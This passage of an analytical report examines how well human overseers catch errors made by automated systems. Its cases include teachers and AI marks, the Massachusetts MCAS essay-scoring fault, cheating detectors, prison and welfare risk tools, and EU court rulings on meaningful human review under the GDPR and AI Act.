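*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* gives a better reason for caution, which is that most comparisons measure steps in care, such as asking the right questions or following a guideline. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on such steps do not always make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which notes and plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. But the objection applies equally to claims for doctors, since nobody has shown that a doctor's review of a superior system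 improves patients' health.

When a system has outperformed doctors at a narrow task with real patients, the evidence is against having doctors reconsider every output and follow their own view whenever they disagree with the system. The AI Act does not require this, because it lets overseers override the system but does not oblige them to.

A clinician can still contribute facts the system lacks. Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest through her stethoscope. She credits the AI tool with making sure she did not overlook what the sound meant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool read only what officers typed, so it depended on her to hear the sound and record it. A model's score on a written case therefore shows only how it performs when someone has already gathered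 and recorded the findings well.

Someone also has to check whether the system works as well in a particular hospital as it did in the trial. When researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past British mammograms, it found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in a trial installation at 12 sites, the new images differed from the earlier ones and the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed adjusting.

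A doctor who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to notice such a problem. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not work out the miss rate from the alerts they received, because a missed case produces no alert.

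## Do teachers correct machine marks and warnings?

Teachers correct some of a machine's mistakes, but there is much less evidence about them than about clinicians. Medical researchers have run randomised trials with thousands of real patients. The main evidence on teachers comes from two online experiments from summer 2026, in which each participant marked one piece of work, and from a few cases of software going wrong in real schools and universities.

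### Marks that were three points off

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report what they call the first experimental evidence on whether teachers can spot and correct inaccurate AI marks. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece and showed each one an exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grader.

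The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one right answer, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average.

| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
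| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, so on average teachers removed about half of the error when the mark was too low and a little over a third when it was too high. These averages do not show how many teachers caught the mistake. A distance of 1.6 could mean that about half accepted the 5 and the rest restored the 8, or that every teacher raised the mark about halfway.

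The AI label made a difference only when the mark was too harsh. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label left marks 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark. They suggest teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw a strict AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh, and they gave these ratings only after marking.

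The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a head teacher may well choose such a person as overseer.

Real marking is harder than this task because teachers don't get a list of right answers. Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong, so it cannot show how often teachers change correct ones. It also had no group that marked without suggestions, and some teachers might have given a weak pupil more than 2 anyway. The same researchers registered a trial that includes a group without AI, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025). Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned another, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), with 3,000 teachers, some of whom would work with an assistant designed to be harsh.

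The planted errors resemble those that real AI models make. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that researchers tested three leading models on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models put between 35% and 65% of essays in the same grade band as human examiners, whose own marks are not a perfect standard, and were least accurate at the boundaries between grades. They undervalued the best work, overvalued the weakest, and gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. The Greek teachers only partly corrected errors of this kind, where marks were too close to the middle.

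### A zero that should have been a six

In 2025, software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state exams (MCAS). The software scores essays by comparing them with examples that people have marked, and people then rescore 10% of the essays as a check. The state education department learned of the fault only after it sent preliminary results to school districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

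In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the pupils' essays, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. Two scores were off by one and two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said an average of one or two students were affected in each affected district, although 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

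The fault affected about one essay in 540, which was probably too few for the routine check to reveal it. If the errors and the 10% sample were both random, about 140 of the 75,000 rescored essays would have been affected. Those faulty scores would not have stood out, because the people rescoring would also have disagreed with the software about many essays it had scored properly. Even if every wrong score had been six points too low, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points, so averages would not have revealed the fault either.

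The teacher could see the essay and the score side by side and knew that the pupil wrote well, so a zero was obviously strange. Someone reviewing statewide results would see it as one zero among many. The teacher would probably not have questioned a score that was only one point off.

Under the AI Act, the exam authority's examiners would probably oversee such an exam, and the teacher in Lowell would have had no formal role. The teacher was able to point out the problem because Massachusetts gives districts time each year to report problems before results become final.

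Some authorities are reducing human checks. Government Technology reports that New Jersey began moving away from having both a person and a machine score each piece of writing. Under the older arrangement, a second person read the essay if the two scores were far apart, which should have caught an essay that was given a zero but deserved a six.

### Warnings about pupils who may drop out

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used the Dropout Early Warning System to estimate how likely each middle school pupil was to finish high school on time. The software used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including race, family income and test scores, and sorted pupils into risk categories. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 pupils.

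About 97% of the pupils in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% of those in the high-risk category. The warnings were therefore informative, since high-risk pupils were about ten times as likely not to graduate on time. Some of the high-risk pupils who graduated on time had been wrongly flagged, while others may have received help that worked because of the warning.

False warnings can be more common in one group of students than another, even when a warning implies the same chance of graduating in both. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Suppose the software used only two risk categories, and that 97% of low-risk students and 70% of high-risk students in each group graduated on time. It would then have to label about one in ten White students and eight in ten Black students high-risk. Among students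 who graduated on time, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 8% of the White students and 76% of the Black students.

The real figures will differ, because Wisconsin used more categories and the system was not equally accurate for all groups. Perdomo and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate for non-White students. They also warn of the opposite error, in which the system could have given White students priority over non-White students who were equally at risk.

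School counsellors were the main users and consulted the scores when new pupils entered ninth grade. The state recommended, but did not require, that they look at high-risk pupils first. It offered training and a guide to the scores. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did in response. The state therefore could not tell whether counsellors were correcting, following or ignoring the software.

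Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the scores helped by comparing otherwise similar pupils just on either side of the cut-off between categories. Being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the scores may have had no effect. The researchers also argue that the state could have chosen pupils for extra help just as well by looking only at their schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state.

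Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores in October 2023 and told districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### Which cheating detectors need an overseer?

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems for monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Proctoring software, which may monitor a student through a webcam during an online exam, is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies. Its overseer can at least check a warning against the recording. If the software flags a student for looking away from the screen, the recording may show that someone had walked into the room.

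Text detectors, which estimate how much of an essay AI wrote, are harder to classify. A detector sold for checking exam scripts may well fall under the same entry. Coursework written at home is not a test in the ordinary sense, so a detector for coursework may fall outside that entry. A coursework detector could still be high-risk as a tool for evaluating learning outcomes, but only if the provider intends its results to affect marks. A university might therefore have no duty to appoint an overseer for a detector, even if it influences teachers' marking every day.

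An AI detector's report can greatly affect the mark a teacher gives. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers marked the same Chinese course paper, each with a report from an invented AI detector. Teachers whose report showed 7% AI content gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100, while those whose report showed 87% gave it 61. The average fell to 52 when the 87% report also had four formulaic sentences highlighted in red and included advice to review them. Highlighting made no significant difference to the mark when the percentage was low.

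A teacher who thinks AI wrote a paper has some reason to give it less credit for originality. But the teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower, at 2.9 out of 7 when the report had a high percentage and highlighting, compared with 4.5 with neither. An argument's structure is the same whoever wrote it, so the report must have changed how they read the paper.

The experiment compared two extreme percentages, and no teacher marked the paper without a report. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detector. Teachers who know these tools better might be more sceptical, though the warned recruiters in Germany and Italy showed that knowing about a tool's faults may not be enough.

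### When staff treat a flag as proof

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the AI detector from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use.

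Emails and documents obtained by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The detector marked 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, he received the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Turnitin warns that its reports may be wrong and should not be the only basis for action against a student.

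A false accusation does harm even if the university later withdraws it. A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for her university to clear her, while her transcript showed "results withheld". She believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate position. In her case, a hearing at the end of the process came too late to be effective oversight.

Staff had little to check the reports against. A teacher can check a machine's mark by rereading the essay, but the text alone rarely proves who wrote it. The university therefore asked students to show how they had worked, which in practice left them to prove their innocence.

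Even a small error rate affects many students. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are unrelated, a student who submits 24 essays during a degree has about a 21% chance of at least one false flag. The real risk is unlikely to be the same for every student, because detectors react to style. Du and colleagues cite research in which some detectors disproportionately misclassified the work of non-native English writers.

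High scores are also common. Turnitin reported that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). A university that opened a case for each of these would investigate one submission in ten. Even if the detector was right, some of the students would have done nothing wrong, because some courses allow AI.

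### Knowing the pupil but not the answer

A teacher often knows things about a pupil that are not in the software's data. Teachers in the Greek experiment mentioned illness, learning difficulties and lessons a class had missed because its teacher was away. This knowledge can expose an error, as it did in Lowell, but it can also lead a teacher to reward effort when an exam is supposed to measure only the work. It is lost when someone else does the review. Students at Australian Catholic University complained that the staff they had to convince knew little about their degrees.

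Teachers also seldom find out whether an override was right. If a teacher raises an essay's mark from 12 to 14, no later test will show whether the new mark is right, as a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right. Dropout warnings can be checked against what happens to the pupil, but only years later, and the result is ambiguous. If a counsellor helps a high-risk pupil who then graduates, she cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or her help worked.

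*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* links this lack of feedback to overconfidence. In the study, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each required, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were right 29.4% of the time. A low figure is expected if the AI is the better judge, but teachers who never learn that they are usually wrong in these disagreements have no reason to become more careful about overriding the AI.

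Many teachers work with software chosen by others. In Massachusetts, the state decided how to score essays, and at Australian Catholic University, the leadership decided which detector to use. Leah Kaufmann, an academic and union official at the university, said that "the buck stops with the person out the front of the class", but she thought that it should not. According to internal documents, the university knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before abandoning it in March 2025.

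A staff member who doubts a detector may not be able to stop the process even in a single case. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student who had to attend a misconduct hearing after a detector flagged their writing. At the hearing, which lasted about five minutes, the student heard that the university's representative knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

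## What gives an overseer reason to disagree or to go along?

In most of the experiments on recruiters, doctors and teachers, participants lost little by disagreeing with the software. At work, an overseer who suspects a mistake has to find the time to look into it, and she may have to defend her override to a manager.

### When checking pays

Suppose for the moment that an overseer cares only about her own time. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *e* the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check reveals the error, and *L* the time she loses when an error gets through. Checking pays only if

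*c* < *e* × *q* × *L*

Suppose a teacher needs 6 minutes to check a machine's mark and finds 60% of the wrong marks she checks. Each wrong mark she accepts leads to an average of two hours of complaints and meetings. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.60 × 120 = 7.2 minutes on average, slightly more than the 6 minutes it takes. If the supplier halves the error rate, a check saves only 3.6 minutes, and she spends less time overall by accepting every mark unchecked. At an error rate of 8.3%, checking saves as much time as it takes.

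| Tool's error rate | Average time that a 6-minute check saves | Loss per missed error above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5% | 3.6 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1% | 0.7 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A more accurate marking tool can leave pupils worse off if the teacher checks its marks less. When the tool gets 10% of marks wrong, the teacher checks everything and lets through 4 wrong marks in 100. When it gets 5% wrong, she checks nothing and lets through all 5. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters had a similar result.

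The formula includes only what the teacher loses. A pupil may miss out on a university place because of a wrong mark. If that harm is equivalent to 50 hours of work, checking even the 1% tool prevents 18 minutes' worth of harm for 6 minutes of effort, but the teacher gains less than a minute. A conscientious teacher counts some of the pupil's loss as her own, which raises *L*. Recruiters may give less weight to an applicant's loss, because the HR staff interviewed in the European study put their company's interests first and because applicants seldom find out that the software wrongly rejected them.

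### Only disagreement needs a reason

An overseer who overrides the software often has to write down why, and the decision can then be traced to her. If she agrees with the software, she usually doesn't have to explain why, and she can blame the software if its output was wrong.

If the teacher needs 20 minutes to justify each override, catching an error saves her 100 minutes instead of 120. Checking a mark from the tool with the 10% error rate then saves 6 minutes on average, exactly as long as the check takes. If she also overrides 5% of the correct marks, justifying those overrides adds an average of 0.9 minutes per check, so checking takes more time than it saves.

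Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. If a prison official overrides a "high risk" rating and the man she releases attacks someone, people can trace the decision to her. If she follows the rating and keeps a harmless man in prison, he has no chance to prove the rating wrong. An official who fears blame or a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow a high rating even when she doubts it.

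### Paying people to check

An employer could offer a bonus for every error an overseer catches, but the bonus has to grow as the software improves. If the teacher lost nothing else by missing an error, she would need a bonus of more than 1,000 minutes' pay per error with the tool that is wrong in 1% of cases, and more than 10,000 with one that is wrong in 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a general version of this result by Bastani and Cachon, in which the cost of sustaining human effort by paying for accuracy rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

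Another option is to reward overseers for checking. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reward for visible checking leads more workers to verify the AI's output, though the benefit varies with their abilities. In practice, visible checking may not be careful, because someone can leave a file open without reading it.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without suitable incentives to check or override an AI accepted its recommendations by default, even when their own judgement would have been better. More targeted bonuses improved the joint results of people and AI, but made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better.

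### Job centres in Poland

The best-documented override rates come from public authorities rather than schools, personnel departments or hospitals. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used simple scoring software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and chose from preset answers. The software then added up points by a hidden formula and proposed a category. The clerk made the final choice, but had to justify it only if it differed from the proposal. Clerks changed the proposed category in fewer than 4% of cases.

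Job centre clerks had several reasons to go along with the category the software chose. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. The ministry kept the scoring secret, so clerks could not easily show that it had gone wrong. The job centres were also short of staff, and a better category often gained the client little. In 2011, before the software arrived, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any help from an employment programme.

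The override rate doesn't capture all disagreement. HIIG reports that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to suit the client. A clerk could do that by entering different answers, which produced the category she wanted without her having to justify an override.

In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of Polish job-centre staff called the system they used useless in their everyday work. OeAW's *Human in the loop*, a seminar announcement, mentions evidence that frontline staff nevertheless relied on the system too much. Staff can evidently follow software without thinking highly of it. *How Context Matters*, by the seminar's speaker, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), attributes how staff oversaw the system to policy, organisation, professionalism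 and technology, as well as to the habits of individual clerks.

### Prisons in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates risks such as a prisoner committing a violent crime after release or failing to return from leave. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings, and officials consider the resulting ratings when they decide on leave, transfers and parole. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says about 750 people work with the tool every day. About 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information entered.

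The official estimated that the validators' decisions matched the tool's in at least 95% of cases. Telos, a Spanish magazine, cites a similar figure from the newspaper La Vanguardia, which reported that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009.

Such figures could mean that staff approve whatever the tool produces, but staff may also have good reason to agree with it. They supply the information behind each rating, so the rating already reflects their view of the prisoner. The tool may also be about as good as their own judgement. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as comparable in accuracy to human experts, but he also finds it more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be noticeably stricter on their own, they should contradict it more often, so the tool probably does influence them.

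### What an override rate can show

An overseer's override rate alone doesn't show how well she catches errors. The share of all outputs she overrides is *h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*), where *h* is her hit rate, *f* her false alarm rate and *e* the system's error rate. Suppose a system is wrong in 4% of cases. An overseer who catches three quarters of its errors and leaves every correct output alone overrides 3% of outputs. A colleague who overrides 3% of outputs at random has the same override rate but catches almost none of the errors.

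How often overseers contradict a tool limits how many of its errors they can correct. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, includes data on prisoners released in 2015 and followed until 2020. About 6.8% returned to prison for a violent crime. The tool's full assessment had failed to rate 72% of these people as high-risk, and it had rated 10% of the others as high-risk. At these rates, 1,000 assessments would include about 49 people who reoffended violently without a high rating and 93 who received a high rating but did not reoffend violently, for a total of 142 wrong predictions. If staff contradicted the tool in 3.2% of these assessments, they could have corrected at most 32 of those errors, which is fewer than a quarter.

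This comparison is rough, because the 3.2% covers all uses of the tool and the audit counts a medium rating as a miss if the person reoffends. An overseer can usually catch a wrong exam mark, but can't always catch a wrong forecast, because no official could have foreseen every later crime.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode their software, and did so more when it was wrong. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It used records from welfare, criminal justice and health services to predict whether a child would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. The staff member screening a call saw a score from 1 to 20. If the score for predicted risk of placement was 18 or higher, the call was also labeled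 "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

For some time, a fault made database queries return zeros in place of other values, so the software sometimes calculated a family's risk score from incomplete information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those in which the screeners had no choice.

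Screeners sent 66% of all calls with a mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, a modest difference. Taking 34% as their false alarm rate gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.24, far below the 1.8 of the teacher in the earlier example. But a screener might decline to investigate for reasons other than the score, such as what the caller had said or a recent investigation, so many overrides of correctly calculated labels may have been sensible.

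The screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the screeners had chosen well. Calls that should have had a mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

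The screeners took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, although the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%.

The study examined past decisions, and the fault did not affect calls at random. It also measured errors against the score the software should have shown, which could itself be wrong about a child's risk. Still, trained staff were making decisions about real children, and nobody had planted the errors.

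### What the screeners' job gave them

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did well, but they discussed the likely reasons with county staff. The screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the records themselves, so they could still see the correct number of earlier welfare cases when the software had wrongly counted zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. New staff who have always worked with the tool may not do as well.

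In the checking model, *c* was low because a screener had to consider the call anyway, and *q* was high because she had information the software had not used. She also had a strong reason to avoid a mistake, since a child she failed to protect might be badly hurt. This may explain why screeners corrected scores that were too low more reliably than ones that were too high.

The need for a supervisor's approval would be expected to discourage overrides, but it may also have made them easier, because a screener whose supervisor agreed did not have to bear the decision alone. Polish clerks also met the people concerned, but they had to fit what they learned into preset answers and justify any departure from a secret formula.

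In Catalonia, the staff's judgement and the software's rating are less independent. If a psychologist misjudges a prisoner and enters that judgement, the rating and her own opinion will probably be wrong in the same way. In Allegheny County, the fault was in how data was transferred, so someone with access to the original records could work around it. A tool that had the right data but weighed it poorly would have been harder to correct. Even so, the screeners apparently corrected individual scores without discovering the fault behind them.

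### The employer's case for checking less

Organisations usually buy such software to save time, and full checking can use up most of the time saved. Suppose a school has 1,000 essays to mark and each takes 12 minutes by hand, or 200 hours in total. Spending 6 minutes checking each machine mark would take 100 hours. If the head insists on a check as thorough as marking by hand, the school saves no time and still has to pay for the software.

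If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, the 100 hours of checking would find about 6 of the 10 wrong marks, or nearly 17 hours for each one found. The head could reasonably conclude that pupils would gain more if teachers spent those hours teaching. This argument is weaker where an error can end a life or a career, and weaker still if nobody has measured the tool's error rate in that school.

Many employers will therefore check selectively. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes how German banks do this. Their scoring systems approve clearly good loan applications and reject clearly bad ones, and only the unclear cases go to a risk analyst. This preserves most of the time saved and gives the analyst cases where her judgement can matter. But she may never see a case that the system wrongly treats as clear, and the front-desk staff who meet the customer have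 no authority to change a clear result. One adviser described parents on leave from work who he had thought could not get a mortgage. He asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually, and the parents benefited.

Workload can also undermine selective checking. If a manager judges overseers by the number of cases they finish, time spent checking counts against them. An employer that raises the target as soon as the software arrives takes away the time overseers would need to check.

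Catalan prison boards made about 45,000 decisions on prisoners' classification and leave in 2023, or roughly 870 a week. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no up-to-date risk assessment at the time. Overwork may not be the only reason, but staff who struggle to keep risk ratings current probably have little time to question them.

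### Protection for staff who object

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while "the systems penalize exactly that person". This is an opinion piece, not a study of how employers treat such staff, but the law leaves room for the problem. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give the overseer authority and support, yet Article 26 does not expressly forbid a manager from giving her a poor appraisal for overriding too often. An employer that punished sound overrides would arguably have failed to give her real authority, but she might have to prove that the overrides were the reason for the appraisal.

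A hospital that protects radiologists who override the software must still be able to question them, and to intervene when one endangers patients by repeatedly dismissing correct warnings. To judge her fairly, it must also review cases in which she agreed with the software. A manager who reviews only overrides will find the warnings she wrongly dismissed but miss the software's errors that she accepted, and she will soon learn that agreeing is less likely to get her into trouble.

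## When does the law treat a human review as real?

An overseer who lacks the time and backing to disagree may do little more than sign. Courts and data protection authorities already have to decide whether such a signature counts as human review, because Article 22 of the GDPR is in force, while the AI Act's standard of effective oversight is still pending. Article 22 also applies more widely, to any software that makes important decisions about people from their personal data, whether or not it is high-risk.

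### What Article 22 restricts

The restriction on solely automated decisions is worded as a right, and it covers only decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The recitals give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, read the right as a general prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

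The exceptions allow an organisation to leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

To make a fully automated decision based on health data, a hospital also needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This condition would apply to software that chose treatments by itself, however accurate it was. For schools, under a recital, fully automated decisions of this kind should not concern children.

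Most disputes about human review are about whether a decision was "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities interpreted that word in guidelines last revised in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them as requiring that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to a passage quoted on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account. A recruiter who looks only at the software's score is not taking other factors into account.

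### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan from the behaviour of others with similar characteristics. OQ asked to see her data and have some entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the decisions. The Hesse state data protection commissioner took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

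The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. They also considered the score's effect on people significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, loan applicants like OQ would have had no way to obtain an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

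The judges did not ask what the bank's employees did with the file. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court, was more explicit about them. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), he argued that the score tends to predetermine the bank's decision, which leaves the bank a purely formal role. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores. The result might have been different if there had been evidence that lenders often departed from the score.

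An employer that buys candidate scores from an outside firm, and rejects almost everyone below a certain score, is in a similar position to the bank. The outside firm's score could be the decision, and a recruiter's signature on the rejections would not take that decision outside Article 22. The judgment is harder to apply to an employer that runs the tool itself, because the argument about missing explanations depended on three parties being involved. In that case, a court would have to examine what the recruiter contributed to the employer's own decision.

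### Uber's fraud team

Amsterdam courts twice examined the human review behind Uber's deactivation of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and reached opposite conclusions. According to Uber, software flagged suspicious behaviour, such as repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. A specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports. The drivers had not contested Uber's description, and EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven.

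On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned this finding for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translated by Fountain Court, 2023, a London barristers' chambers).

The appeal court looked for signs that a person had influenced the outcome. Uber's protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the software's findings, but Uber did not explain how those facts had affected these decisions, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Biber adds that Uber's privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as automated, and that its messages to drivers did not mention any specific conduct. *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, notes that the court also had no examples or figures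 for cases where the team had spoken to a blocked driver before making the final decision.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. All four cases involved the same software and the same kind of review, so the court evidently judged each decision separately rather than Uber's procedure as a whole.

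In two linked judgments on the same day, the court classed several other systems at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decision-making, including the calculation of drivers' "fraud probability scores". According to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, such scores helped determine drivers' work and pay rates.

The test also determines what people can find out. Metikoš reports that the Amsterdam court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Under that ruling, a company that proves real human review escapes both the prohibition on such decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm's logic, so a rejected applicant may learn less under the GDPR because a recruiter read her CV. Austria's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in 2020, and Metikoš prefers it because an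 algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision.

### A fine for blocking first

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for not informing them properly. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low.

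*Automated decisions* (2026), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore gives little guidance on hasty or half-hearted reviews. It does show that even a temporary measure can affect people significantly, since blocked drivers lost their income from Uber.

It also suggests that the review must happen before the decision takes effect. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions beforehand, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A later review can unblock a driver but cannot restore lost days of work. Baum and Laux draw a similar line in their taxonomy, based on whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long the review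 takes. By that standard, a recruiter who checks a batch of rejections before the employer sends them can still change the outcome, but one who reviews last week's rejections is mainly improving the next round.

Uber has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling on the fine. The company says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them, according to a training firm's blog post, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). A foundation has also brought a collective claim in the Netherlands, arguing that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break the same rule (published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website).

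### A stricter rule for Italian officials

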